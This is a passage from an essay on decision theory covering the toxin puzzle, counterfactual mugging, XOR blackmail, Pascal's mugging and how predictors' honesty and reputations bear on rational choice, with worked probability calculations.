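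This reply is limited, because a causal decision theorist will bind themselves only if doing so can still influence the forecast. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate this with an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher has copied the agent's original code and may release a virus that will cost them both $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. After the code has been copied, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself to always refuse. If it follows CDT, it declines, because rewriting itself now can't change what the researcher learns from the old code. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change. Similarly, if the driver had formed her opinion of you last week by reading your letters, CDT would give you no reason to sign a contract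 today.

### Intending to drink a toxin

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an offer from an eccentric billionaire. The billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do you no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you form the intention, the money will be in your bank account hours before the time you intended to drink.

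It is worth being ill for a day to get a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You know this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink it when you expect to have no reason to.

Kavka's puzzle is closer to Parfit's hitchhiker than it looks. A driver who detects lies learns only whether a traveller sincerely expects to pay. A traveller who honestly meant to pay but changed their mind at the cash machine would pass her test and keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude this case by assuming that travellers know what they will do when they arrive. Kavka's puzzle needs no such assumption, because anyone who thinks about the offer can see that they will have no reason to drink the toxin.

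Kavka assumes the test of your intention is perfect. Wapner (2024) replaces it with a fallible lie detector and reports that current methods correctly classify about 70% to 80% of true statements and a similar proportion of lies. If both figures are 75%, someone who intends to drink the toxin has a 75% chance of getting the million and someone who only pretends has a 25% chance, so a sincere intention is worth $500,000 more on average. A less accurate test reduces the reward for a sincere intention but doesn't make one easier to form.

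### Gauthier's defence of keeping commitments

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational person could form the intention because it would be rational to carry it out. McClennen (1988) reports in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that Gauthier had argued, in his earlier book *Morals by Agreement*, that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme even when another act would get you more. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) applies similar reasoning to promises and threats. He holds that the right way to deliberate is whichever makes your life go best overall, and that an act is rational if such deliberation leads to it.

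In practice, you compare carrying out your plan with never having adopted it. A hitchhiker who pays is alive and $1,000 poorer, but would probably be dead without the plan. Someone who drinks the toxin has a million dollars and a day of illness, and would have had neither without the plan. Both should therefore carry out their plans. But carrying out a threat that has failed to deter anyone usually leaves you worse off than if you had never made it, so on this test you should not carry it out.

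In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, Levy rejects Gauthier's argument that if an intention is rational, so is acting on it. He also rejects a simpler version, which treats intending to drink the toxin as promising yourself that you will, because an intention is not a promise.

Gauthier's comparison omits the best outcome, which is to adopt the plan, collect the reward and then abandon the plan. He can answer that nobody who would abandon the plan could have adopted it sincerely. That is a good answer at midnight, when the intention is tested, but by the afternoon the reward has been paid, and a causal decision theorist will see no reason to keep excluding the option. Under FDT, whether you should drink depends on how the billionaire reads intentions. You should drink if he models how you will decide in the afternoon, but not if he merely detects a feeling of resolve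 that has no connection with what you do later.

### When paying protects your reputation

So far you were never going to deal with the driver again. If you might need another ride, CDT can recommend paying too. Suppose that drivers share the names of people who cheat them and never help those people again, and let *d* be the probability that you will one day need a second rescue. Keeping the $1,000 gains you *K* now and costs you *d* × *M* on average, so you should pay if

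*d* > *K*/*M*

which is 0.1% with these sums. Nobody has to predict anything for this to work. Paying today causes future drivers to trust you.

The causal reason disappears when you know that a ride is your last. If drivers know it too, they won't take you whatever your reputation, so you have no reason to protect your reputation on the ride before. If everyone knows from the start how many rides there will be, the same reasoning applies to every earlier ride, back to the first. Thought experiments therefore usually exclude any future dealings. Neal's two embezzlers, for example, are certain that they will never be in the same situation again, so neither can hope to influence what the other does next time.

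A prediction based on your reputation can be as accurate as one based on your face and still lead to different advice. Suppose one driver knows only that you have paid on all ten previous occasions, and estimates by the rule of succession that you are 92% likely to pay again. Another knows nothing about your past but reads faces, and is right about 92% of people. CDT gives you a reason to pay the first driver if anyone will consult your record again, but no reason to pay the second, because paying cannot change what she saw in your face. FDT might give you a reason to pay either driver, but the reason is clearer with the second if she has worked out how you would reason in the city.

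### Deserving trust that you have already received

In *Deserving Trust / Grokking Newcomb's Problem*, Critch argues that ordinary trust is often structured like the second case. Someone gets to know you, decides that you won't exploit them and gives you a valuable opportunity. You could now let them down, perhaps without anyone finding out. Critch compares this to a transparent Newcomb problem with a mediocre predictor.

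In his example, the predictor makes a perfect forecast 10% of the time and a random one the other 90%. A disposition to leave the $1,000 then raises your chance of getting the million by 10 percentage points, which is worth $100,000. More generally, being loyal is the better disposition when *m* × *V* is more than loyalty costs, where *m* is how much more likely people are to trust you if you are loyal and *V* is what their trust is worth to you. An opportunity worth $10,000 would justify a $500 sacrifice if loyal people were more than five percentage points more likely to get it.

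That explains why you should want to be loyal, but not why you should stay loyal once you have the money. Critch's answer resembles Neal's argument that you might be the predictor's simulation. The person who trusted you may have imagined how you would behave, and your current reasoning might be part of what they imagined. Critch calls it a logical fallacy to be certain you are the real chooser. You might object that you are conscious and a friend's mental picture of you isn't. He replies that a predictor who is right about you must have correctly represented what you do when you believe you are conscious, so your decision can't depend on the difference.

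The reply is reasonable for a predictor who reproduces your reasoning in detail, but most friends don't do that. They predict what you'll do from how you have treated them, what others say about you and whether you seem nervous. Their picture of you probably doesn't include anything that could think it was you. Critch says only that the strength of the consideration depends on how well they understood you, and for a casual acquaintance it might be close to zero.

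Critch also cites Paul Christiano, a researcher who defends integrity on broader grounds. Christiano's rule is to choose acts by their consequences, but to imagine that choosing an act makes everyone know you are the kind of person who would choose it. If you are thinking about breaking a promise, you also count what you would lose if the other person had known beforehand that you would break it. Sometimes the benefits will still be greater, so the rule doesn't forbid all lying or promise-breaking.

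In practice, people base their beliefs about you on your past behaviour, the behaviour of people like you, gossip, guesswork and your body language. Christiano thinks nearly all of these give you some reason to act with integrity, and that his rule roughly adds up those reasons. He also argues that secrecy helps a cheater less than you might expect. If Alice has a 5% chance of catching Bob cheating instead of a 50% chance, she needs a penalty ten times as large to deter him. She will also have seen only a tenth as many such cases, so each one should affect her opinion more.

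A causal decision theorist can accept much of this, because in everyday life people do find things out and remember them. But they can't accept the part of the rule that counts beliefs people formed before you acted. If you are certain that nobody will ever learn that you broke a promise, the only reasons left for keeping it are non-causal, as they were when you had reached the city and owed the driver $1,000.

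### A promise about a coin that landed the other way

In all these cases the chooser makes the promise and the other party must decide whether to believe it. When the predictor makes the promise, you have to judge its honesty as well as its accuracy. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which you can never receive what was promised yourself.

Omega, the predictor, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, and you will never see Omega again. Nesov stipulates that Omega can predict you and is completely trustworthy.

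Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth

1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. Now let *h* be the probability that Omega really would have paid you on heads. If its predictions are perfect, paying is the better policy when

1/2 × *h* × $10,000 > 1/2 × $100

or when *h* is above 1%. If Omega's accuracy is *R*, it sometimes rewards people who would have refused, and the condition becomes

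(2*R* − 1) × *h* > 1%

| Omega's accuracy | Honesty needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 90% | 1.25% |
| 60% | 5% |
| 51% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 100% |

The policy's value depends on the predictor's accuracy multiplied by its honesty, so too little of either can make the policy worthless. A predictor who is right about everyone but never pays gives the chooser no more reason to follow the policy than one who pays generously at random.

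These figures assume that even a dishonest Omega tosses a real coin. A swindler would presumably skip the toss and tell everyone it landed tails. If you assign probability *h* to facing an honest and perfect predictor, and the remaining probability to facing a swindler, paying is the better policy only if *h* is above about 2%. The threshold doubles because the swindler asks for money every time, while an honest Omega asks only half the time.

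It would also be hard for Omega to establish a track record in this game. When a player's coin lands tails, you can see whether they pay but not what Omega would have given them, and when it lands heads, you can see whether Omega pays but not whether the player would have. Because no game shows both, even thousands of games wouldn't directly show that Omega rewarded the people who would have paid. Omega could address this by giving a third party a written forecast of the player's choice before each toss. You could then test Omega's accuracy by comparing the forecasts with what players do on tails, and its honesty by comparing the forecasts with what it pays on heads.

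### Whether to pay once the coin has landed

Under both CDT and EDT, you should keep the $100, because you know that the coin landed tails and paying neither causes nor indicates anything good. You should pay under FDT, at least in the form that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, in which you choose a policy for responding to whatever you might observe.

The main argument for paying is that, before the toss, you would have wanted to be someone who pays. Nesov notes that if you had known about the game, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you ever refused Omega. One commenter makes the same point by imagining that the coin has landed heads. Omega appears and apologises for not giving you $10,000, because it has worked out that you would have refused to pay, and you wish you were someone who pays.

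Soares and Fallenstein defend choosing policies in general. Someone who chooses policies can always adopt the policy of doing whatever looks best after each observation, but someone who always acts that way can't imitate every other policy. Choosing the best policy therefore can't do worse on average, as judged from before the observations. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines this idea with treating your choice as the output of an algorithm that may be running in several places.

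Another commenter offers an everyday comparison. A prize company has two $100 tickets left, one of which will win $10,000, and it comes to your house while you are out. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Many people would feel that they owed Bob $100, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But you will see Bob again and may want another favour from him, so part of the reason for repaying him is causal. Bob has also lost $100, whereas Omega has lost nothing.

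The case against paying is that you will still be $100 poorer and get nothing for it. Nesov supposes that the coin was bound to land tails, which rules out the consolation that another version of you collects the money in a parallel world. A one-boxer in Newcomb's problem usually finds a million dollars, and a payer in Parfit's hitchhiker is alive, but everyone who pays Omega has already lost the coin toss.

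By Gauthier's test, you should abandon the policy of paying Omega, as you would abandon a failed threat, because carrying it out would leave you $100 worse off than if you had never adopted it. His defence of keeping commitments therefore covers paying the driver and drinking the toxin, but not paying Omega. This seems a natural place to draw the line for anyone who wants to pay the driver and keep the $100, though it means giving up a policy that was worth $4,950 before the toss.

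A second objection is that you might have met a different predictor. One commenter invents No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If *p* is your probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, paying Omega is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is the better policy only if *p* is below about 33%. Defenders of paying reply that Omega is standing in front of you and you have no evidence that No-mega exists. But a policy is supposed to be one you would have chosen before you met either of them, so defenders who use this reply have to say which of your present beliefs should count when judging a policy.

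### How much depends on Omega's honesty

Some readers complain that the case for paying depends entirely on the stipulation of perfect trustworthiness. In real life, a stranger who asks you for $100 and says you would have won $10,000 if a coin had landed differently is almost certainly running a scam. Committing yourself in advance to pay such people would mainly attract swindlers.

This seems right as practical advice, because most people would sensibly rate the honesty of a stranger with this story far below the 1% or 2% needed. It is less convincing as an objection to the thought experiment, because the theories disagree even when *h* is 1. CDT and EDT recommend refusing even an Omega with a flawless reputation, so doubts about its honesty can't explain the disagreement.

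The stipulation becomes harder to accept as the request gets worse. One commenter imagines Omega asking you to murder 15 people because it would have revealed an immensely valuable secret if the coin had landed heads. Another replies that you would then be more likely to have gone insane than to have met Omega. A third proposes a world where Omega is familiar and people have long seen it keep such promises. That would be the right sort of evidence, although a history of keeping promises about money might be weak evidence about much larger promises.

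Perfect honesty is also in tension with one way Omega might make its predictions. The LessWrong post *Omega lies* points out that if Omega simulates you to learn what you would do on tails, it has to tell the simulated you that the coin landed tails even when it landed heads. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, it tells the simulated chooser that it has already filled the box. A causal decision theorist might pay because they could be the simulation, in which case paying would cause the real chooser to receive $10,000. But if Omega never says anything false, even to simulations, then hearing that the coin landed tails proves that you are real, and the causal reason to pay disappears.

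Commenters suggest several ways around this. Omega might predict you without simulating you, as a programmer can often tell what a short program will do without running it. Omega might say that either it is simulating you or the coin landed tails, which would be true in both cases. Or the simulated coin might have landed tails in the simulated world, in which case Omega was talking about a different coin. Under the second suggestion, Omega stays honest and you still have a causal reason to pay, but what you know when you choose is different.

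### XOR blackmail and the honest letter

A predictor can also use a reputation for honesty to take people's money. In XOR blackmail, an evidential decision theorist pays the predictor $1,000 because her letter about termites is always true.

Soares and Fallenstein devised the original version, which they called Evidential Blackmail. An artificial agent owns shares in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the agent $150 million. A researcher known for honesty finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts how the agent would respond to a message asking for $100 million. He sends the message only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent won't pay. An agent that would pay loses about $100.2 million on average, and one that would refuse loses $600,000.

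The researcher's reputation matters because EDT treats paying as good news only to the extent that the message is believable. In the termite version, suppose an infestation costs $1,000,000 and 10% of houses have termites. Let *h* be your probability, before any letter arrives, that the sender follows the rule she describes, and suppose she otherwise sends the same letter to everyone. If *h* is 50%, then once you receive the letter, your probability of having termites is about 5% if you pay and 18% if you refuse. An evidential decision theorist would then pay up to about $129,000, and would pay the $1,000 she asks for even if *h* were only slightly above 0.5%.

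Under CDT and FDT, *h* makes no difference, because paying doesn't remove termites whether or not the letter is true. *Cheating Death in Damascus* calculates that paying is $1,000 worse regardless of the chance of termites. That slightly overstates the cost, because people who would pay never get a letter when they have termites. If 10% of houses have termites, the average cost is $900.

Suppose you have termites, get the letter and refuse to pay. CDT and FDT differ about what would have happened otherwise. According to CDT, if you had paid, you would still have received the letter and had termites, which would mean that an infallible predictor had made a mistake. According to FDT, if you were someone who paid, you would have had termites but never received the letter.

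Yudkowsky's *Termite dilemma* objects to the word "blackmail", because the sender didn't put the termites there and isn't threatening to do anything. She can make money by finding evidentialists with sound houses and writing to them. She has no direct reason to write to people who would refuse to pay, but she might do so when they have termites, because a record of true letters helps her collect money from others. The people who refuse then get an accurate warning for free.

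That record would closely resemble the one in Newcomb's problem. Everyone who paid had a sound house, and everyone who refused had termites. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 owners of each kind.

| | Who gets a letter | Average loss among those who get one | Average loss among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners who would pay | 900 people, none with termites | $1,000 | $100,900 |
| Owners who would refuse | 100 people, all with termites | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

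The letters went to the luckiest payers and the unluckiest refusers, so if you looked only at people who had received letters, payers would seem to do a thousand times better than refusers. In Newcomb's problem, everyone gets to choose and the record covers them all, so the predictor doesn't select players in this way. You would therefore need to know who is missing from any predictor's record before relying on it.

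*Cheating Death in Damascus* calls cases like this fatal to EDT. An evidential decision theorist could answer that someone holding the letter is no longer a random homeowner, and that the third column gives the right figures for people in that position. They took one box on the same principle. But before any letters go out, they would pay up to $900 to bind themselves to refuse, so they too want a policy in advance that they later abandon.

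Sjölander complains that writers on these problems often say which theory gets a case right without defining what it means for a theory to do well, and he cites the paper by Levinstein and Soares as an example. He judges a rule by what would happen if a whole population followed it. By that standard, refusing is the better rule, because a population that had learned to refuse would have just as many termites, but each person would be $900 better off on average.

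## Pascal's mugging: promises from a stranger with no record

Omega can ask you for $100 because you know that it keeps its word. Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment about how far a stranger with no such reputation can make up for it by promising more. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that you should commit yourself to God because any chance of infinite happiness outweighs whatever you would give up. Unlike the wager, the mugging involves only finite rewards.

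### The wallet and the five dollars

Bostrom (2009) tells the story as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to bring back twice its value tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger raises the offer to ten times its value. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise, and Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000. The mugger then offers 2,000 times the wallet's value. The wallet holds 10 livres, so he is promising 20,000, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of that is worth 20 livres on average.

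Pascal still refuses, with good reason. He might give a promise of 100 livres a 1 in 1,000 chance of being kept, but he thinks the mugger is much less likely to deliver 20,000, and doubts that the mugger even has that much.

The mugger now claims to have magic powers from the Seventh Dimension, which let him give people extra happy days of life. Pascal values 2,000 happy days exactly twice as much as 1,000, with no upper limit. The mugger asks how likely it is that he has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) in return. On average, that is worth

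10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days

Pascal can find no flaw in this and hands over his wallet.

Pascal's mistake seems to have been answering the mugger's last question. He had let the probability depend on the size of the promise when the reward was money, but when it was happy days of life, he gave a single probability for every possible promise, and the mugger then chose the size. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann made this objection and called a probability that ignores the size of the payout extremely implausible.

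The original version, in Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), doesn't depend on this mistake. A stranger claims to have magic powers from outside our world, which is supposedly a simulation, and threatens to use them to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless you hand over $5. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

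Promises of huge numbers cause trouble because the numbers are easy to describe. One standard way of setting prior probabilities is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit it takes to write the hypothesis as a computer program. A 20-bit hypothesis then starts at about one in a million. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a mugger who offers to save a googol (10¹⁰⁰) lives. If the mugger's full story about magic and simulations takes more than 332 bits to write down, its probability is low enough to cancel out the promise. To cancel out a promise of a googolplex lives (1 followed by a googol zeros), the story would need to be about a googol bits long. But changing "googol" to "googolplex" adds very few bits, so the probability hardly changes while the promise grows enormously.

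Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's numbers are too small to cause this problem, because he would put the chance that a random stranger has such powers below 1 in 10¹⁸. He originally worried about an artificial intelligence that calculated in this way, because it would act on the result, whereas people dismiss the mugger and keep their $5.

### How fast the probability has to fall

Let *K* be the value of what the stranger asks for and *X* the value of what she promises. Her honesty, *h*, is the probability that she will keep the promise if you pay. If you would get nothing by refusing, paying is the better bet when

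*h* × *X* > *K*

The mugger can make *X* as large as she likes, so the choice depends on how *h* changes as *X* grows. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* distinguishes three patterns. The table shows what each promise is worth on average under each pattern, assuming that a promise of 100 livres has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest.

| Promise (livres) | If *h* falls more slowly than the promise grows (as 1/√*X*) | If *h* falls equally fast (as 1/*X*) | If *h* falls faster (as 1/*X*²) |
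|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.0000001 |

In the first pattern, someone will hand over a wallet containing 10 livres for any promise above a million. In the other two, someone who refuses a promise of 100 livres will also refuse every larger one.

If the mugger promises money, the probability that he will pay surely falls fast enough, eventually, to offset the larger sum. Nobody can pay more money than exists, and a liar can easily add zeros, so an enormous promise is itself a sign of lying. The mugger therefore had to offer Pascal something other than money.

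*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects to assigning a promise a probability that falls faster than the promise grows. Suppose the mugger asks for a penny 2,000 times instead of $20 once, and reduces each promise to match. You might then accept every penny offer but refuse the $20 offer, though the totals are the same. This objection seems weak when applied to real strangers, who presumably keep small promises more often than large ones. You could also wait after the first penny to see whether the mugger kept her promise.

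Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, raise a harder problem. Their Pascal refuses to give one probability for all promises and instead gives a formula for the chance that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss:

1 / (10⁶ × (*x* + 1,000))

No promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. But the mugger introduces his Boss, who has arranged that whenever the mugger promises *x* days, 2^*x* colleagues silently promise the same. If each colleague is as likely to deliver as the mugger, a promise of 100 days is now worth about 10²³ days on average. Even if Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion that the colleagues are real, the promise is still worth more than 100,000 days.

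Pascal can fix this by putting 2^*x* in the denominator, but he would be changing his formula only because he disliked the result. The mugger could always invent a more powerful Boss, and Pascal admits he has no independent reason to prefer one formula to another.

### Why the evidential and causal theories agree

Evidential and causal decision theory (EDT and CDT) disagree about Newcomb's problem because your choice is evidence about a box the predictor has already filled. But if the mugger is honest, handing over your wallet today will cause him to reward you tomorrow. Both theories therefore use the same value of *h*, and given Pascal's probabilities and values, both recommend paying. Dominance can't settle the choice, because what you do affects whether you get the reward.

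Pascal's mugging differs from counterfactual mugging, where the coin has already landed and you know you will get nothing for paying. Pascal's mugging is a problem for the rule of maximising expected utility, which EDT and CDT share, so Hájek and Jackson set aside the difference between the two theories in a footnote in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*.

### Hanson's reason for a shrinking probability

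In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why *h* should fall as the number of people at stake rises. If one person's choice determines the fate of *N* people, very few of them can be in that position. Before you look at any evidence, the chance that you are the one who decides should therefore be roughly 1/*N*. The expected number of lives you save by paying is then about *N* × 1/*N* = 1, however many the mugger mentions.

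Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and considers it by far the best rationale he has heard. With that penalty alone, saving one life for $5 would still be a bargain, so he also keeps the penalty for complicated hypotheses.

The main objection is that no evidence could convince you that so much was at stake. In the story in Yudkowsky's 2013 post, you refuse to pay because you think the chance of saving a googolplex lives is one in a googolplex. The mugger tears a hole in the sky, and you still refuse, because nothing a human brain can experience would be strong enough evidence. A few days later, a colleague finds simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. They also imply that we could have a googolplex descendants, so you have to reject the equations too.

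However, strong enough evidence could still lead you to pay under the leverage penalty. Suppose the hole in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. Your probability for the mugger's claim rises from 1/*N* to a billion/*N*, so paying $5 saves a billion lives on average. You would pay because of the evidence, and a larger *N* would make no difference.

This result is attractive, but you would be paying someone you were still practically certain was lying, which Yudkowsky finds suspicious. If he saw the sky open, he would conclude that his original probability had been wrong and listen carefully to what the mugger said next. That seems sensible, although he admits that he hasn't fully specified when to reconsider a probability this way.

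Another objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* is that the penalty would make us absurdly pessimistic about global warming, since any solution would affect billions or trillions of future people. Yudkowsky answers this kind of worry by arguing that ordinary evidence can overcome a penalty of that size. He estimates a prior probability of about 10⁻⁶⁸ that the humans who have lived so far are responsible for 10⁸⁰ future lives. Overcoming this takes only about 226 bits of evidence, which you can get by looking around the room and seeing that you live on Earth.

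Hanson's argument also doesn't clearly apply to Bostrom's mugger, who promises all the happy days to Pascal. Only one person's fate is at stake, so counting people gives no reason to assign his promise a tiny probability. Yudkowsky suggests counting points in a chain of causes instead, which might cover this case but is less intuitive.

### Muggers who reward refusal

Hiller and Hasan think Pascal can keep his wallet without changing how he handles small probabilities. A stranger in their dialogue points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he turned the mugger down. If this is just as likely as the mugger keeping his promise, the two possibilities cancel out, and Pascal loses 10 livres by paying. They compare this to the reply to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward unbelief. They think the mugger's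 trick is to draw attention to the remote benefits of paying and away from the equally remote benefits of refusing.

Yudkowsky replies that the probabilities would have to match almost exactly, and nothing guarantees that they do. With Bostrom's figures, the chance of a reward for refusing would have to be within 1% of the chance of a reward for paying, or the difference would be worth more than the wallet. If the mugger promised 1,000 times as many days, the margin would shrink to 0.001%. The mugger's promise to reward payment is also presumably at least slight evidence that he would reward payment rather than refusal.

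Hiller and Hasan answer that the mugger's request for the wallet is evidence against his having limitless powers, since someone who had them would hardly need 10 livres. That is plausible, but it doesn't restore the balance. If he does have powers, he still seems more likely to reward people who do what he asks than people who don't. Hiller and Hasan claim only that Pascal has no reason to favour one side, not that the balance is an objective fact. They accept that if Pascal did have such a reason, perhaps he should pay.

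### Limiting utility or ignoring tiny probabilities

If there is a limit to how good an outcome can be for Pascal, then past some point the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Suppose the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and no outcome could be worth more to him than 100,000 happy days. He should then keep the wallet unless the mugger's chance of delivering is above 1 in 100,000.

*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* objects that an immortal who reached the limit would have no reason to do anything else, and might sit down and starve. A limit that you approached ever more slowly but never reached would avoid this, though you would still care less and less about further improvements. Choosing the limit is also hard. If it is too high, the mugger can still win, and if it is too low, you will turn down opportunities worth having.

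A limit is harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake. If the badness of deaths has a limit, then beyond some number, another billion deaths hardly matter. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's first post accept this, but most of us would want to say the later victims matter as much as the earlier ones.

One of those commenters, Neel Krishnaswami, argues that nothing is lost by using a limit, because you can replace any positive utility *f* with *f*/(*f* + 1), which never reaches 1 and keeps every outcome in the same order. But this changes which gambles you should take. If one prize has a utility of 1 and another 10, a 50% chance of the second has an expected utility of 5, so you should prefer it to the first prize. After the replacement, the first prize has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.45, so you should prefer the first prize.

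Another way to stop the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson cite the philosopher Nicholas Smith, who holds that in any decision there is some probability small enough for a rational person to ignore. This rule fits how most people would respond to the mugger, but others can exploit anyone who follows it. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes a friend who ignores any probability of 1/20 or less. You offer to roll a 20-sided die and give him a penny unless it lands on 20, in which case he gives you everything he owns. He ignores the chance of a 20 and accepts. If you play 20 times, you have a 64% chance of ruining him.

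A smaller cutoff doesn't solve the problem, because you can divide any risk into smaller ones. As Hiller and Hasan point out, the mugger might knock Pascal out at any moment in the next few seconds. The chance of it happening in any particular quadrillionth of a second is negligible, but Pascal would be foolish to ignore all these chances and stay where he is.

Some bets seem worth taking even though they are very unlikely to win. Hájek and Jackson describe Kaczmarek's example of a warlord who has medicine that could save millions of people and will release it in return for your wallet, but only if it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow is extremely unlikely, but giving her the wallet seems reasonable, or at least more reasonable than giving it to the mugger. The difference may be that you understand how it could snow, so perhaps you should ignore only far-fetched possibilities. Several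 philosophers have tried to make this idea precise, but Hájek and Jackson report that most of their solutions lead to new paradoxes.

The general view behind the mugging is fanaticism, which holds that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, there is a finite benefit so large that a chance of getting it with that probability is better. A fanatic might let 1,000 people die for a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a billion, since that would save 100,000 people on average. Many people find this absurd, but Hájek and Jackson cite Beckstead and Thomas's argument that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either be extraordinarily averse to risk or have circular preferences. Hayden Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism. The question is still open, so it would be premature to treat the mugging as proof that small probabilities don't count.

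### A policy of refusing

In practice, most people would probably refuse because paying would attract more muggers. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post make this point, and one observes that if you paid, anyone could control your decisions just by mentioning big enough numbers.

Suppose that paying once would bring Pascal 1,000 more muggers, all liars, and that he would pay each of them the equivalent of one happy day. If he pays the first mugger, he then loses 1,001 happy days for an expected gain of 100, so he should refuse. EDT and CDT can both accept this reason, since paying causes the later muggings.

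But the expected loss from attracting liars is finite, so the first mugger can outweigh it by promising more. If he offers 100 times as many days, the expected gain rises from 100 days to 10,000. And if Pascal gives each later mugger the same odds as the first, he should be glad to meet them, because each one adds an expected 100 days. The reply therefore works only if Pascal already has another reason to think paying the later muggers is a bad bet.

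A policy of refusing is most convincing against threats from people who choose their victims carefully. If the mugger approached you because he predicted that you would give in, functional decision theory (FDT) gives you a reason to refuse, since he would probably have left you alone if you were someone who refused. This reasoning doesn't help if he approaches everyone. It also doesn't help if he makes promises instead of threats, because people who always refuse would miss any real offers.

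A policy about muggers also doesn't cover people who haven't asked you for anything. Hájek and Jackson point out that there is some tiny chance any passer-by would reward you enormously for your wallet, so by the same reasoning you should perhaps go up to people and give it to them.

### What a record of small promises would add

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagines that the mugger has mugged you before over minor things and has always kept his word. He and an imaginary mugger who rewards refusal would then no longer balance out, because you would have evidence that this one does what he says. Another commenter replies that he is still far more likely to have developed a brain disease that makes him lie than to have acquired magic powers. Both seem right, since the record makes the mugger more credible, but not nearly enough to make his story believable.

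A good record can mislead even when the promise is only about money. Suppose a stranger has promised people $100 on 100 occasions and has always paid. By the rule of succession, there is about a 99% chance that she will keep her next promise. But that figure assumes the next promise is like the others, so it may not hold if she now promises you $1 million.

She might always pay, or she might pay only when the stake is too small to be worth keeping. Either way she would have kept all 100 promises, so the record doesn't favour either explanation. Suppose you began with a 10% chance that she always pays, an 80% chance that she pays only when the stake is small, and a 10% chance that she pays half the time at random. The record practically rules out the last possibility. You should now be almost certain that she would pay another $100, but only about 11% confident that she would pay $1 million.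 A thousand more kept promises of $100 wouldn't change the 11% figure.

*Variable Temptations and Black Mark Reputations* (Aperjis, Miao and Zeckhauser, 2010) models this kind of behaviour. One person decides whether to trust another, who can then reward the trust and get 1, or betray it and get 1 + *x*, where *x* is the strength of the temptation. Temptation varies from one encounter to the next, and only the person facing it knows how strong it is. She betrays the trust when *x* is greater than what she expects to lose in future dealings by damaging her reputation. If her reputation is worth $5,000 to her, for example, she might keep every promise to pay $100 but break a promise to pay $1 million.

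Aperjis and colleagues complain that real records often leave out how much was at stake. They note that eBay's summary score counts a seller's positive and negative ratings but doesn't show the prices of the items that received negative ones. A seller could therefore be honest about hundreds of cheap items and occasionally cheat on a very expensive one.

Their model also implies that if everyone is equally moral and the record shows only past betrayals, people with *more* betrayals are less likely to betray again, because they are closer to losing everyone's trust. In practice, people differ in honesty, so a bad record is usually still a bad sign. But the model illustrates why people can behave well without having good character.

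To judge whether the stranger would pay $1 million, you need to know how she behaved when she could have kept a similar amount. Even one payment of that size would be stronger evidence than the 100 small ones. Omega's record is much better in this respect, because each one-boxer in the 100 observed games found $1 million. That record would be weaker evidence about a game with a prize of $1 billion.

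### A stranger who claims to be a Newcomb predictor

Suppose a stranger with no record offers you Newcomb's problem, with *K* dollars in the transparent box and a promised prize of *M* dollars in the opaque one. Let *h* be the probability that she is honest, meaning that she has predicted your choice and followed the usual rule, and let *R* be her accuracy if she is honest. If she is not, the opaque box is empty. Assume that your choice is no evidence about whether she is honest.

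Under EDT, the expected values are

V(one box) = *h* × *R* × *M*

V(both boxes) = *K* + *h* × (1 − *R*) × *M*

and you should take one box when

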